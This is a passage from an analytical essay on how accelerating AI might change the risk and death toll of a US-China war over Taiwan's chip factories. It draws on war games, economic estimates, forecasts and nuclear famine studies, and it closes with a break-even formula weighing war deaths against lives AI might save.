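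Faster AI makes these controls hurt China more, because losing access to the best chips matters more as the chips become more useful. People who fear that the controls make war more likely can point to Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, after the United States cut off its oil that summer. But Japan couldn't continue its war in China without oil, while China today makes many of its own chips and can find others abroad. So far, China has responded to the controls mainly by building up its industry and concentrating on cheap, efficient models. Rhodium also expects Beijing to retaliate against tighter controls by using its control over minerals and other supplies, which would be serious but far short of war.

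The controls might even reduce the risk of war by slowing China's military use of AI, since an army with worse AI might be less confident of winning. But if Chinese leaders expected the controls to make their army fall steadily further behind, they could face the kind of decline that, in bargaining theory, can lead to preventive war. There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger.

### Denying the chips to a rival

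China would probably find it hard to profit from capturing the factories. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to them, so even accurate strikes could damage the factories. Bloomberg also expects that cyberattacks could cut off their power and water, and that engineers might refuse to work during a siege. If China captured a working industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island, and the factories couldn't run for long without foreign supplies.

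China would find it much easier to stop Taiwan's chip factories from supplying anyone than to capture them intact. This option looks more attractive the more a government believes in an AI race, because it would rather see both sides set back than fall behind alone. The United States could have the same motive to disable the factories if China was about to capture them intact.

A blockade might not stop chip production quickly, however. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, modeled this in the war games that Cancian describes. Chips and most of their materials are light enough to move by air, so production could continue if aircraft could still fly and the factories had priority for electricity. If nothing reached Taiwan, chip production would continue after natural gas ran out. In the ninth week coal would run out too, electricity would fall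 to 24 percent of its normal level, and nearly all chip production would stop. With larger fuel stocks and rationing, production would fall to about half by the twelfth week.

Stopping production would also leave the chips already in data centers untouched, so a blockade would gain much time only if it came early, as the strike simulations suggest. Faster AI could make a state more willing to deny chips to its rival, because each year's production would be worth more, but it could also shorten the period in which doing so would help. Beijing's motive seems weak at present because China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, according to Rendall and colleagues.

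### Moving the factories

If the United States could get enough chips from Arizona, it would have one less reason to defend Taiwan, and China might fear American intervention less. Some Taiwanese therefore have reason to worry about TSMC's expansion abroad, even though it makes the rest of the world less vulnerable.

The United States also has interests in Taiwan besides chips. It promised by law in 1979 to keep the ability to resist attempts to coerce the island, and it sent aircraft carriers to the area during the 1995–96 crisis. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has argued that losing Taiwan would break a chain of islands that restrains China's navy and would damage America's credibility with its allies. These reasons would remain even if all advanced chips were made in the United States. But Trump has questioned why the United States should defend Taiwan, so an economic reason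 may matter more now than under earlier presidents.

Moving chip production out of Taiwan could delay a war or hasten it, depending on what China wants. If China mainly wants Taiwan, it has a reason to wait until America needs the island less. If it mainly wants to stop American AI, it has a reason to act before the new factories open. China's statements and past behavior suggest that it mainly wants Taiwan, so waiting seems more likely.

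Speeding up AI doesn't speed up the construction of chip factories by nearly as much. The United States would still depend heavily on Taiwan for chips if the most dangerous period of an AI race came in 2029, but more of the Arizona plants would probably be running if it came in 2036. Faster AI could therefore cause the fear of falling behind to peak in the years when a war over Taiwan would do the most damage to American AI.

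### What the war games found

The best-known public war games about Taiwan come from CSIS. *The First Battle of the Next War* simulated a Chinese invasion set in 2026. CSIS ran the game 24 times, using past operations and weapons data to decide the results of battles. The designers estimated how many troops China could land partly by studying Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands, according to a summary on The Republic of Agora.

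In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. The victory also did lasting harm to America's position in the world. In the standard scenario, the United States lost 270 aircraft and 17 ships, while China lost 155 aircraft and 138 ships (Responsible Statecraft, 2023).

For the second study, published in 2025, CSIS ran 26 games about a blockade in 2028. In 21 of them, the project's staff kept both sides at fixed levels of violence for 20 simulated weeks, to learn what would happen at each level. Four of these levels show how quickly the deaths increased:

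| What each side does | Deaths among Taiwan and its allies | Chinese deaths |
|---|---|---|
| China boards merchant ships; Taiwan stays in its own waters | 0 | 0 |
| China uses submarines and mines; Taiwan fights back alone | 2,256 | 206 |
| China attacks ships openly; the United States escorts convoys | about 3,700 | about 2,700 |
| Both sides extend the war to each other's bases | 20,529 | 13,515 |

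These figures cover only the crews of ships and aircraft, not people killed on land, so the true toll of the widest war would be higher. The bloodless version wasn't stable, because only 13 percent of merchant ships got through and Taiwan would have had to make concessions, fight or get help.

In the other five games, outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, could choose how far to escalate. Two became general wars, in which American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan. In others the players managed to de-escalate. At CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), the retired admiral Scott Swift suggested that China might present its operation as a quarantine, a legal measure within its own territory, to avoid committing an act of war. This could make it harder for other countries to agree on a response.

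The CSIS games don't test whether the silicon shield works, because in all of them China had already decided to act. The blockade study excluded nuclear weapons, and its players were told to make the most effective moves they could rather than the ones a real government would make. A large lead in military AI could also make the losses much higher or much lower. The games are most useful for showing that a limited operation would be hard to keep limited.

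The German Marshall Fund volume describes an invasion in which China loses about 100,000 personnel before it withdraws. The editor gave contributors this figure as a starting point so that they could discuss the consequences of the same war, whereas the CSIS results came from war games.

*Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise on cyberattacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taiwan without starting an open war. *How China Can Take a Port in Taiwan* (Sayers and Spencer-Churchill, November 2026) concludes that China can't yet land enough marines to hold the most suitable ports against a Taiwanese counterattack. If Chinese commanders agree, an invasion is less likely for now, whatever happens in AI. But faster AI could provide better cyber weapons, which might make pressure short of an invasion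 more attractive.

### What a war would cost the world economy

Bloomberg Economics has published the most detailed recent estimate. In its model, a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year. It gives these losses in economic output for three scenarios:

| Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War with US involvement | 9.6% | 11% | 6.6% | 40% |
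| Full blockade | 5.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| Higher tensions without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | Not given |

Some bystanders would lose more than either superpower. South Korea's output would fall by 23 percent and Japan's by 14.7 percent.

Bloomberg adds up the damage from lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. It assumes that a factory short of chips cuts its output by the same proportion. In the war scenario, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 percent, and that of other industries that use chips by 65 percent. Trade between the United States and China stops, and America's allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods. Bloomberg based the 40 percent loss for Taiwan on other modern wars, not on the model.

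Some assumptions make the total too high. Bloomberg thinks a war might last only a few months but calculates the losses as if it lasted a year, and it does the same for the blockade. Companies with large stocks of chips could also keep working for a while. In the CSIS study, chip production continued through the first weeks of even a complete blockade, but Bloomberg assumes a blockade cuts off Taiwan's output from the start.

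Other assumptions make the total too low. Bloomberg leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals, and thinks a crash in AI investment could be worse than its model predicts. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15 percent of world output. Above all, the estimate assumes that no one uses nuclear weapons and that neither superpower attacks the other's homeland, so it would be meaningless for a nuclear war.

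The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its website Vision of Humanity, also estimates that a full war would cost about $10 trillion. It estimates that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion, or 2.8 percent of world output, about half of Bloomberg's estimate. But it expects a blockade to shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40 percent, three times Bloomberg's figure. Wright and Vest cite an earlier Rhodium estimate, based on very conservative assumptions, of at least $2 trillion to $3 trillion for a limited conflict. All these estimates put the loss in the trillions of dollars, but they differ on much else.

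Faster AI would probably increase all these figures, since more of the economy would depend on a steady supply of new chips. TSMC's ten largest customers already have a combined stock market value of $14 trillion. Greater dependence on chips gives everyone a stronger reason to avoid a war, but it also makes the chip supply a better target for anyone who wants to hurt the United States.

### How much of the risk comes from AI

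Most of the risk of war over Taiwan seems to predate the AI race. Bloomberg attributes the growing danger to China's military buildup, Xi Jinping's impatience, Taiwan's increasingly separate identity and doubts about America's commitment. It names a move towards formal independence as the most likely trigger. None of this depends on AI, and China would almost certainly still claim Taiwan if TSMC moved every factory abroad.

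AI probably matters more once a crisis has begun. It gives the United States a stronger reason to intervene and both sides a stronger reason to consider what would happen to the factories. This could turn a local conflict into a war between nuclear powers, or persuade Beijing not to start one. The evidence on limited operations suggests that the prospect of economic loss has some deterrent effect. The case that anyone would attack Taiwan to win an AI race is still mostly theoretical.

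Speeding up AI accounts for only part of what AI adds to the risk of a war over Taiwan. If progress were somewhat slower, TSMC would still dominate chipmaking, and the United States would probably still restrict China's access to its best chips. Suppose AI accounted for a tenth of the chance of war, and bringing AI forward by two years accounted for a fifth of that tenth. Then acceleration would be responsible for 2 percent of the total. With these illustrative fractions, blaming faster AI for the whole risk would overstate its effect fiftyfold.

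The share could grow quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close and that American companies would build it with Taiwanese chips. Slower AI development would delay that moment and leave more time to build chip factories elsewhere, but it would also give China more time to build the ships it needs for an invasion.

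## Estimates of how likely such a war is and how many would die

Even if acceleration accounts for only a small part of the risk of a great-power war, it could still cause many deaths, because the overall risk is large. To estimate how many, we need to know how likely such a war is and how many people it would kill. Both figures are very uncertain, especially the death toll.

### How often great powers have fought

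Between the defeat of Napoleon in 1815 and the end of World War II in 1945, Europe's great powers fought each other in six wars, or about one every 22 years: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 that created modern Italy and Germany, and the two world wars. American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but no great powers have openly gone to war with each other since.

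If such wars still came at the old rate, the chance of going 73 years without one would be about 3 percent. This suggests that something changed, and nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate. But people do this calculation because they have already noticed the long gap, so the result is weaker evidence of a change than it seems. A common rule of thumb for events that haven't happened in a long time is to add one to the number of events and two to the number of years, then divide the first by the second. That gives a chance of one in 75 a year, or about 13 percent per decade, compared with 37 percent at the old rate.

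The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries and that war between great powers has become much less likely. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, where Braumoeller taught, he thought luck could explain any apparent decline and that the process of escalation behind the two world wars still exists.

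Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, used data on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 to test whether the peace since 1945 reflects a lower risk of war. Long quiet periods can occur by chance even when the underlying risk stays the same, and Clauset calculated that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it clearly stood out from chance. The risk may still have fallen, because when wars are rare, a real decline can take a century to show up in the statistics. The result also depends on the data used. Starting the peaceful period in 1950 instead of 1945 strengthens the evidence for a change, and including civil wars makes the change statistically significant.

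### Forecasts for China, Taiwan and the United States

Forecasters can take account of things a base rate leaves out, such as China's military buildup. Many of the most specific forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that collects people's predictions and scores them. In November 2025, the 575 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) together put the chance at 15 percent, close to the rough base rate. These are some of the site's other forecasts:

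| Event | Deadline | Chance | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active warfare between the US and China | 2027 | 2.5% | 294 | November 2025 |
| US-China fighting that kills at least 100 | 2050 | 44.5% | 79 | Early 2025 |
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan | 2028 | 10% | 886 | November 2025 |
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan | 2035 | 41% | Not given | Mid-2025 |
| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan | 2035 | 70% | 90 | November 2025 |
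| US military response, if China invades | 2035 | 65% | 1,260 | 2024 |
| Nuclear conflict involving the US, China or Taiwan | 2035 | 1.5% | 28 | November 2025 |

Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15 percent chance of a US-China war before 2050. The chance was three times as high on another Metaculus question, which covered any fighting between the two countries that kills at least 100 people by the same date, including a single clash at sea.

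The forecasts are also not very consistent with each other. Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave an earlier forecast of an invasion by 2035. Combined with the 65 percent chance of a US response in Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022), it implies a 27 percent chance of American and Chinese forces fighting over Taiwan, nearly twice the direct forecast of a US-China war. Different people answered the questions at different times, and a brief American intervention might not count as a war. Still, someone who needs one number could defend anything from about 10 to 30 percent for the next decade.

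Experts sound more alarmed. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 experts from 72 countries in November and December 2025 on behalf of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Seventy percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50 percent two years earlier. More than 40 percent expected another world war, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts. However, these figures show how many experts expected each event, not how likely they thought it was. If every expert thought an invasion was 55 percent likely, all of them could answer yes, and the result would be 100 percent.

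A Council on Foreign Relations survey rated a crisis between China and Taiwan at least 50 percent likely in 2026. A crisis can end without a war, so this figure shouldn't go into a calculation of war deaths.

According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), American officials think China is unlikely to invade before 2028 because anti-corruption campaigns have set back its armed forces and Beijing hopes for a favorable result in Taiwan's 2028 election. They think China may consider force after the election if Taiwan's governing party wins again. In the Hoover Institution's *Taiwan* (2026), the China specialist Bonnie Glaser also argues that military purges and the losses China would risk make an invasion less likely.

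### Forecasts of nuclear war

Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), and 10 percent among a sample of the American public. The experts and superforecasters spent a median of nine hours on the work and wrote a median of about 4,200 words of explanation. They thought a conflict between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, so only part of this risk concerns China.

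In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 169 forecasters, the median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert on the subject gave 8 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* compares several surveys and finds typical estimates of 0.25 to 2.5 percent a year for some kind of nuclear war, though it suggests that anything above 1 percent is too high for an average year.

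Opinion can also change quickly. In Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), 78 percent of the experts expected no one to use nuclear weapons in the next ten years, up from 52 percent a year earlier. Less fear that Russia would use them in Ukraine may explain part of the change, but the actual ten-year risk probably didn't fall by half in twelve months.

Dividing the 1.5 percent chance of nuclear conflict on Metaculus by the 15 percent chance of a US-China war gives a one in ten chance that such a war would go nuclear. This estimate is weak because only 28 people answered the nuclear question, and better-informed groups disagree enormously. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters attended workshops on imaginary crises in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. They estimated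 the chance of each further step, from 100 more deaths, through a nuclear alert and the use of nuclear weapons in the region, to a nuclear attack on an American state.

In one scenario about China, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of an attack on an American state differed by a factor of 10^20. Some participants who gave the lowest estimates probably just meant "never", but the disagreement was still huge without those estimates. Experts on nuclear policy were no more or less worried than the forecasters. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought escalation was more likely to stop than to continue after the first nuclear weapon was used. Others thought even limited use would probably lead to all-out war.

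Differences between very small probabilities matter a great deal in a cost-benefit account. Expected deaths are the chance of a war multiplied by the deaths it would cause. If an all-out nuclear war would kill three billion people, a crisis with a one in 100,000 chance of causing one carries 30,000 expected deaths, while a crisis with a one in ten billion chance carries less than one. The estimate also depends on how we combine experts' answers. Suppose nine experts say the chance is one in a million and a tenth says one in a hundred. The median is one in a million, but the average is about one in a thousand. Researchers usually report medians because a few extreme answers can distort an average. But if the tenth expert might be right, the median leaves out almost all of the danger.

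### Asking forecasters about AI

None of these forecasts shows how much of the risk comes from AI. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked professional forecasters about both AI and conflict. The forecasters gave a 20 percent chance that the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know of it by 2038. For China they gave 15 percent. They also gave a 19 percent chance of a deadly air or sea incident between the two countries' forces before 2028. But the published forecasts don't show how much building neural networks into nuclear command systems would change the chance of such an incident.

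A questionnaire for CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* asks experts whether putting AI into military systems makes great-power conflict by 2035 more or less likely, with five possible answers from "much less likely" to "much more likely". The answers could show whether experts think military AI raises or lowers the risk, but not by how much. The question is also about military adoption, not the speed of frontier AI.

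Existing estimates can also overlap. In forecasts of global catastrophes by the group Samotsvety (2024), one forecaster wasn't sure whether to count wars caused by AI under AI or war. Anyone who adds up separate estimates for the two might count the same deaths twice or leave them out.

A Metaculus format in which people forecast the same event under two conditions could help. In its *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, 19 forecasters gave a 10 percent chance of an invasion if China renounced force and 41 percent if it didn't. The 31-point difference doesn't measure how much renouncing force would lower the risk, because a Chinese government willing to do so would probably already be less inclined to invade.

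A question about AI would have the same problem. Tension between the United States and China could make both faster AI and war more likely, even if AI had no effect on war. To get around this, researchers could ask for the chance of a US-China war that kills at least 1,000 people before 2045 if AI can do nearly all AI research by 2028, and the chance if it can't until 2031. They would also have to give a reason for the different dates. A lucky discovery that everyone can use would be a better reason than an export ban, which would also affect the race and the gap between the countries.

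The deadline has to be late enough to include the dangerous years under both faster and slower AI. With a 2031 deadline, slower AI could look safer only because its dangerous years came later. Researchers should also estimate how many people the war would kill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out that AI could leave less time to respond and make failures harder to fix, so it could make a war deadlier as well as more likely.

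Even a well-designed question might not give a useful answer. If acceleration were responsible for 2 percent of a 15 percent risk, as in the illustration about Taiwan, it would add only 0.3 percentage points. No one has a track record showing they can tell a 15 percent risk from a 15.3 percent risk. Forecasters could probably detect a very large effect, but even a small increase in risk could lead to many deaths.

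### From sabotage to a war over Taiwan

A sabotage campaign might kill nobody, and Stuxnet caused no known deaths. But hackers who cut off a data center's electricity might also cut off a hospital's, and a bombing raid at night might kill a few dozen workers. The toll depends much more on how the attacked state responds. The 12-day war of June 2025 killed about a thousand people in Iran, according to its government.

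A conventional war over Taiwan would be far deadlier. In the CSIS blockade games, about 34,000 people died on ships and aircraft when both sides attacked each other's bases, and an invasion would add deaths among soldiers on land and civilians in Taiwan's cities. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has killed several hundred thousand soldiers. A war over Taiwan might end sooner, because neither side could easily replace its ships, but Taiwan's 23 million people would find it much harder to leave than Ukrainians have. Taiwan also imports nearly all its fuel and most of its food, so a long siege could kill people even if China avoided bombing cities.

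A reasonable range for direct deaths is probably tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. The toll could be higher if the United States and China fought for years and attacked each other's industry. This range is a judgment based on other wars, because the CSIS war games weren't designed to estimate civilian deaths.

### Deaths far from the fighting

Wars also kill through disease, hunger and the loss of medical care. In 2008 the Geneva Declaration Secretariat found that the majority of recent wars had caused three to 15 of these indirect deaths for each direct one. In 2023 the Costs of War project at Brown University used a ratio of four to one to estimate that the wars after the September 11 attacks had indirectly killed at least 3.6 million people. These ratios come mainly from long wars in poor countries. Taiwan has good hospitals, and many of the dead in a war there would be sailors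 and pilots, so they might not apply.

Many of the indirect deaths from a war over Taiwan would probably happen elsewhere, because of the damage to trade. In Bloomberg's model, world output falls by 9.6 percent, and poor people have the least protection from a fall in income. In a 2011 study of 59 developing countries, the economists Sarah Baird, Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady found that a 1 percent fall in income per person went with 0.24 to 0.4 more infant deaths per 1,000 births. About 110 million children are born each year in developing countries other than China. At that rate, a 5 percent fall in income there would mean 130,000 to 220,000 more infant deaths in a year, which could exceed the number of soldiers killed in the war.

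Food could also get more expensive. China is a major exporter of fertilizer, and farmers who can't get enough of it harvest less the following season. Rich countries can outbid others for what is left, but many poor families already spend about half their income on food. Medicines could run short too. India makes many of the cheap drugs that African clinics use, and it buys about 70 percent of its imported drug ingredients from China.

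Governments could prevent some of these deaths by keeping food exports open and sending aid, but several countries restricted food exports after Russia invaded Ukraine. The estimate of infant deaths is also based on ordinary recessions, and a war could disrupt supplies in ways that a recession doesn't. Either way, poor countries with no part in the AI race would lose many of the people whom cheaper medicine from faster AI might have saved.

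### Nuclear war and famine

A nuclear war could kill most of its victims through hunger. Burning cities produce soot, and if enough of it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can block sunlight for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the effect on food in 2022, in the journal *Nature Food*. They started with an assumed amount of soot, used a climate model to work out how much colder and darker the world would get, and then calculated how much less farms and fisheries would produce. These are three of their scenarios:

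| War | Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and their allies | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

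In the largest war, at least nine-tenths of the people who starved would live outside the United States and Russia. None of the scenarios is about China, which has more than 600 warheads. A war in which China and the United States attacked each other's cities might resemble the larger war between India and Pakistan, but it could be worse if the United States used much of its arsenal or Russia joined in.

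Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food and that whatever food remains goes to as many people as it can keep alive, while the rest get nothing. People might save many lives by continuing to trade, by eating crops they now feed to animals or by growing food that needs little sunlight. But they might also fight over food or waste it, and then more would die.

The main scientific dispute is about how high the soot would rise. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires themselves for a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 small nuclear weapons. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the climate hardly changed. Robock and other researchers replied that the simulated area, based on a suburb of Atlanta, contained too little fuel and that the simulation ended too early. In 2020, researchers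 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the smoke stayed low when there was little fuel but reached the stratosphere when there was a lot.

Crowded cities in Asia may contain more fuel than an American suburb, but concrete buildings may collapse on their contents and smother the fire. The amount of soot also depends on the targets, since strikes on missile silos in open country would produce far less than strikes on cities. The famine estimates therefore describe a serious possibility rather than a prediction. Even if Reisner and colleagues are right about fires in general, a nuclear war would still kill tens or hundreds of millions of people directly, and more through the collapse of trade and medical care. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, considers both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain, but rejects the claim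 that such a war could end humanity.

### Why the largest wars dominate the total

Large wars are much rarer than small ones but cause most of the deaths. In Clauset's data, wars above any given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. Each tenfold size class therefore causes about three times as many deaths in total as the class below it. If this pattern continued up to wars with 100 million battle deaths, wars with more than 10 million would make up about 1.5 percent of all wars with more than 7,000 but cause two-thirds of the deaths. These figures are rough, because other mathematical curves fit the data about as well. But Pinker, who thinks war has declined, also accepts that a war with 100 million deaths is not astronomically unlikely.

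The same thing happens if we combine the forecasts with the possible death tolls. The numbers below are illustrative, but the chances are roughly in line with the Metaculus forecasts, and the deaths include indirect ones:

| Kind of conflict | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or a small clash | 20% | 100 | 20 | Less than 0.001% |
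| Conventional war | 10% | 1 million | 100,000 | 3% |
| Limited nuclear war | 1% | 50 million | 500,000 | 14% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0.1% | 3 billion | 3 million | 83% |

If there were no famine and an all-out war killed 500 million people, total expected deaths would fall from 3.6 million to 1.1 million, and nuclear war would still account for 91 percent of them.

Whether faster AI makes a war more likely to go nuclear may therefore matter more than whether it makes a war more likely. In this example, raising the chance of a conventional war from 10 to 11 percent would add 10,000 expected deaths. Raising the chance of an all-out nuclear war from 0.1 to 0.11 percent would add 300,000, though no forecaster could reliably detect such a small change.

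## Counting war risk in the costs and benefits of AI speed

An increase in the risk of war too small for forecasters to detect could add about as many expected deaths as getting AI a year sooner might prevent. The best-known cost-benefit analyses of AI weigh its benefits against the chance that it kills everyone, and none of them includes a risk of war that depends on how fast AI develops.

### How existing accounts treat war

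Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below 33 percent.

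A more realistic choice is between launching now and later, when safety research has made AI less dangerous. In this version, about 2.5 percent of the people alive die during each year of waiting, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by a similar amount, or about 1.9 percentage points if that chance starts at 20 percent. Bostrom finds that a developer should wait eight months if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and shouldn't wait at all if it removes a hundredth.

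Bostrom suggests that AI close to AGI could raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. He treats this as a possible rise in the death rate after AGI becomes available but before anyone fully deploys it. More people would then die during a pause, so the best pause is shorter. In the worked example, the death rate doubles, which shortens the best pause only modestly.

The model gives everyone the same chance of dying in any year, so its normal death rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, and that doubling would add 200 million more. A conventional war over Taiwan would barely change the model's death rate. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker choose how fast to reach AGI, many settings favor getting there ahead of schedule, but the model doesn't include any way that going faster raises the risk of war between states.

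Bostrom lists ways a pause could lead to conflict. Campaigning for a pause might draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify their competition. The pause itself might also cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. These are reasonable worries, but the list doesn't include the corresponding dangers of going faster.

#### Jones's economic models

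Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but adds a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. For an average American, a year of life is worth about six times what that person consumes in a year. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as this multiple is below the ratio of growth to risk, which here is ten. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. If people's enjoyment of extra consumption falls slowly as they get richer, they should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If it falls faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio is five, so they shouldn't use the AI at all.

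In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. If their enjoyment of extra consumption falls off at the faster rate, they should accept up to a 4.9 percent chance of extinction for an AI that only makes them richer, and up to 29 percent for one that also halves the death rate. The second figure is higher because longer lives don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption.

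Neither model includes war, but it would be easy to add. Jones treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one in ten chance of extinction, so a war that killed five billion of the world's eight billion people would count as five-eighths of an extinction. If using the AI also caused a 1.1 percent chance of such a war each year, the ratio of growth to risk in the first model would fall from ten to about six, and the best choice would change from using the AI for 40 years to not using it at all. Jones acknowledges that many people think a chance of extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths without extinction. For them, a war that left survivors would count as less than five-eighths of an extinction.

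Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI over the next decade and finds that it would justify spending 15.8 percent of national income each year on prevention. Other dangers would affect the calculation only by reducing the weight given to the future, and Jones expects them to make little difference. It is unclear whether a war that AI made more likely should count as one of these other dangers or as part of the risk from AI.

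#### The 2022 account of AI timelines

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) covers existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come with a single event such as the creation of superintelligence. Waiting another year for superintelligence gives safety researchers more time, which might lower the AI risk by about one percentage point. It also adds a year of state risks, including nuclear war, which total about 0.003 percentage points. The reduction in AI risk from delay therefore seems about 300 times as large as the added state risk, though other dangerous technologies, such as engineered viruses, could reduce or reverse that advantage.

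The one percentage point is a guess, based on a 50 percent risk that 50 years of research would remove. The figure for war comes from an estimate that nuclear war has a one in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, so it leaves out almost every war the forecasters had in mind. A war that killed a billion people might count as zero if the survivors could rebuild. The paper discusses great-power war separately, as something that could make AI more dangerous by ending cooperation between countries, but it treats the chance of war as the same however fast AI arrives.

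### The break-even rule

Suppose that bringing AI forward by a year would prevent *L* deaths but would also make a war that kills *D* people more likely. If the chance of war rises by Δ*p*, expected war deaths rise by Δ*p* × *D*. The lives saved and lost are equal when

Δ*p* = *L* / *D*.

This is the break-even probability. If acceleration raises the chance of war by more than this, it costs more lives than it saves.

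*L* is a one-time gain. Suppose AI will eventually prevent 620,000 deaths a year, or 1 percent of the world's total. If everything happens a year sooner, people get one more year of that benefit, which saves 620,000 lives altogether. The gain would be larger if the yearly benefit kept growing forever.

The table gives the break-even probability, in percentage points, for three values of *L*. "Never" means that even if war were certain, it couldn't cancel the gain by itself.

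| Deaths in the war | AI prevents 0.1% of yearly deaths (*L* = 62,000) | AI prevents 1% (*L* = 620,000) | AI prevents 10% (*L* = 6.2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 62 | Never | Never |
| 1 million | 6.2 | 62 | Never |
| 10 million | 0.62 | 6.2 | 62 |
| 1 billion | 0.0062 | 0.062 | 0.62 |
| 5 billion | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 0.12 |

In the middle column, speeding up AI by a year would have to raise the chance of a war that kills ten million people by 6.2 percentage points to cancel the gain. That is a large increase compared with the Metaculus forecast, which put the chance of any war between the United States and China before 2035 at 15 percent. For a war that kills five billion people, the chance would have to rise by only one in 8,000.

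The case for speed therefore looks strong if people worry only about a conventional war, and fragile if faster AI has any appreciable effect on nuclear war. The break-even probability is proportional to *L*, so someone who expects AI to prevent ten times as many deaths can accept a rise in risk ten times as large. It is also inversely proportional to the death toll, *D*. In the table, *D* varies by a factor of 50,000, while the plausible values of *L* vary by only a factor of 100.

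#### Several kinds of war at once

Acceleration could make several kinds of war more likely at once. The earlier illustration, which covered sabotage, conventional war and two sizes of nuclear war, gave 3.6 million expected deaths over ten years. If a year's acceleration raised all four chances by the same proportion, the added expected deaths would offset its benefits at an increase of about 17 percent. The chance of a conventional war, for example, would rise from 10 percent to 11.7 percent, and the chance of an all-out nuclear war from 0.1 percent to 0.117 percent. If nuclear war caused no famine, the break-even increase would be about 56 percent.

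In the Taiwan illustration, accelerating AI by two years accounted for 2 percent of the risk. If the same fraction applied to all four kinds of conflict, the acceleration would add 72,000 expected deaths. If AI prevented 1 percent of deaths, two years' acceleration would save 1.24 million lives, about 17 times as many. The fractions are invented, so this isn't an argument for speed. But a critic who accepts them would have to believe that AI's medical benefits are very small, or that acceleration affects nuclear war more than the other conflicts.

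#### A war would also delay the benefits

A war could destroy data centers, cut off the supply of chips and take researchers and money away from medicine. If it set AI's benefits back by three years, it would cost another 3*L* lives, or 1.86 million in the middle column. The break-even probability becomes

Δ*p* = *L* / (*D* + 3*L*).

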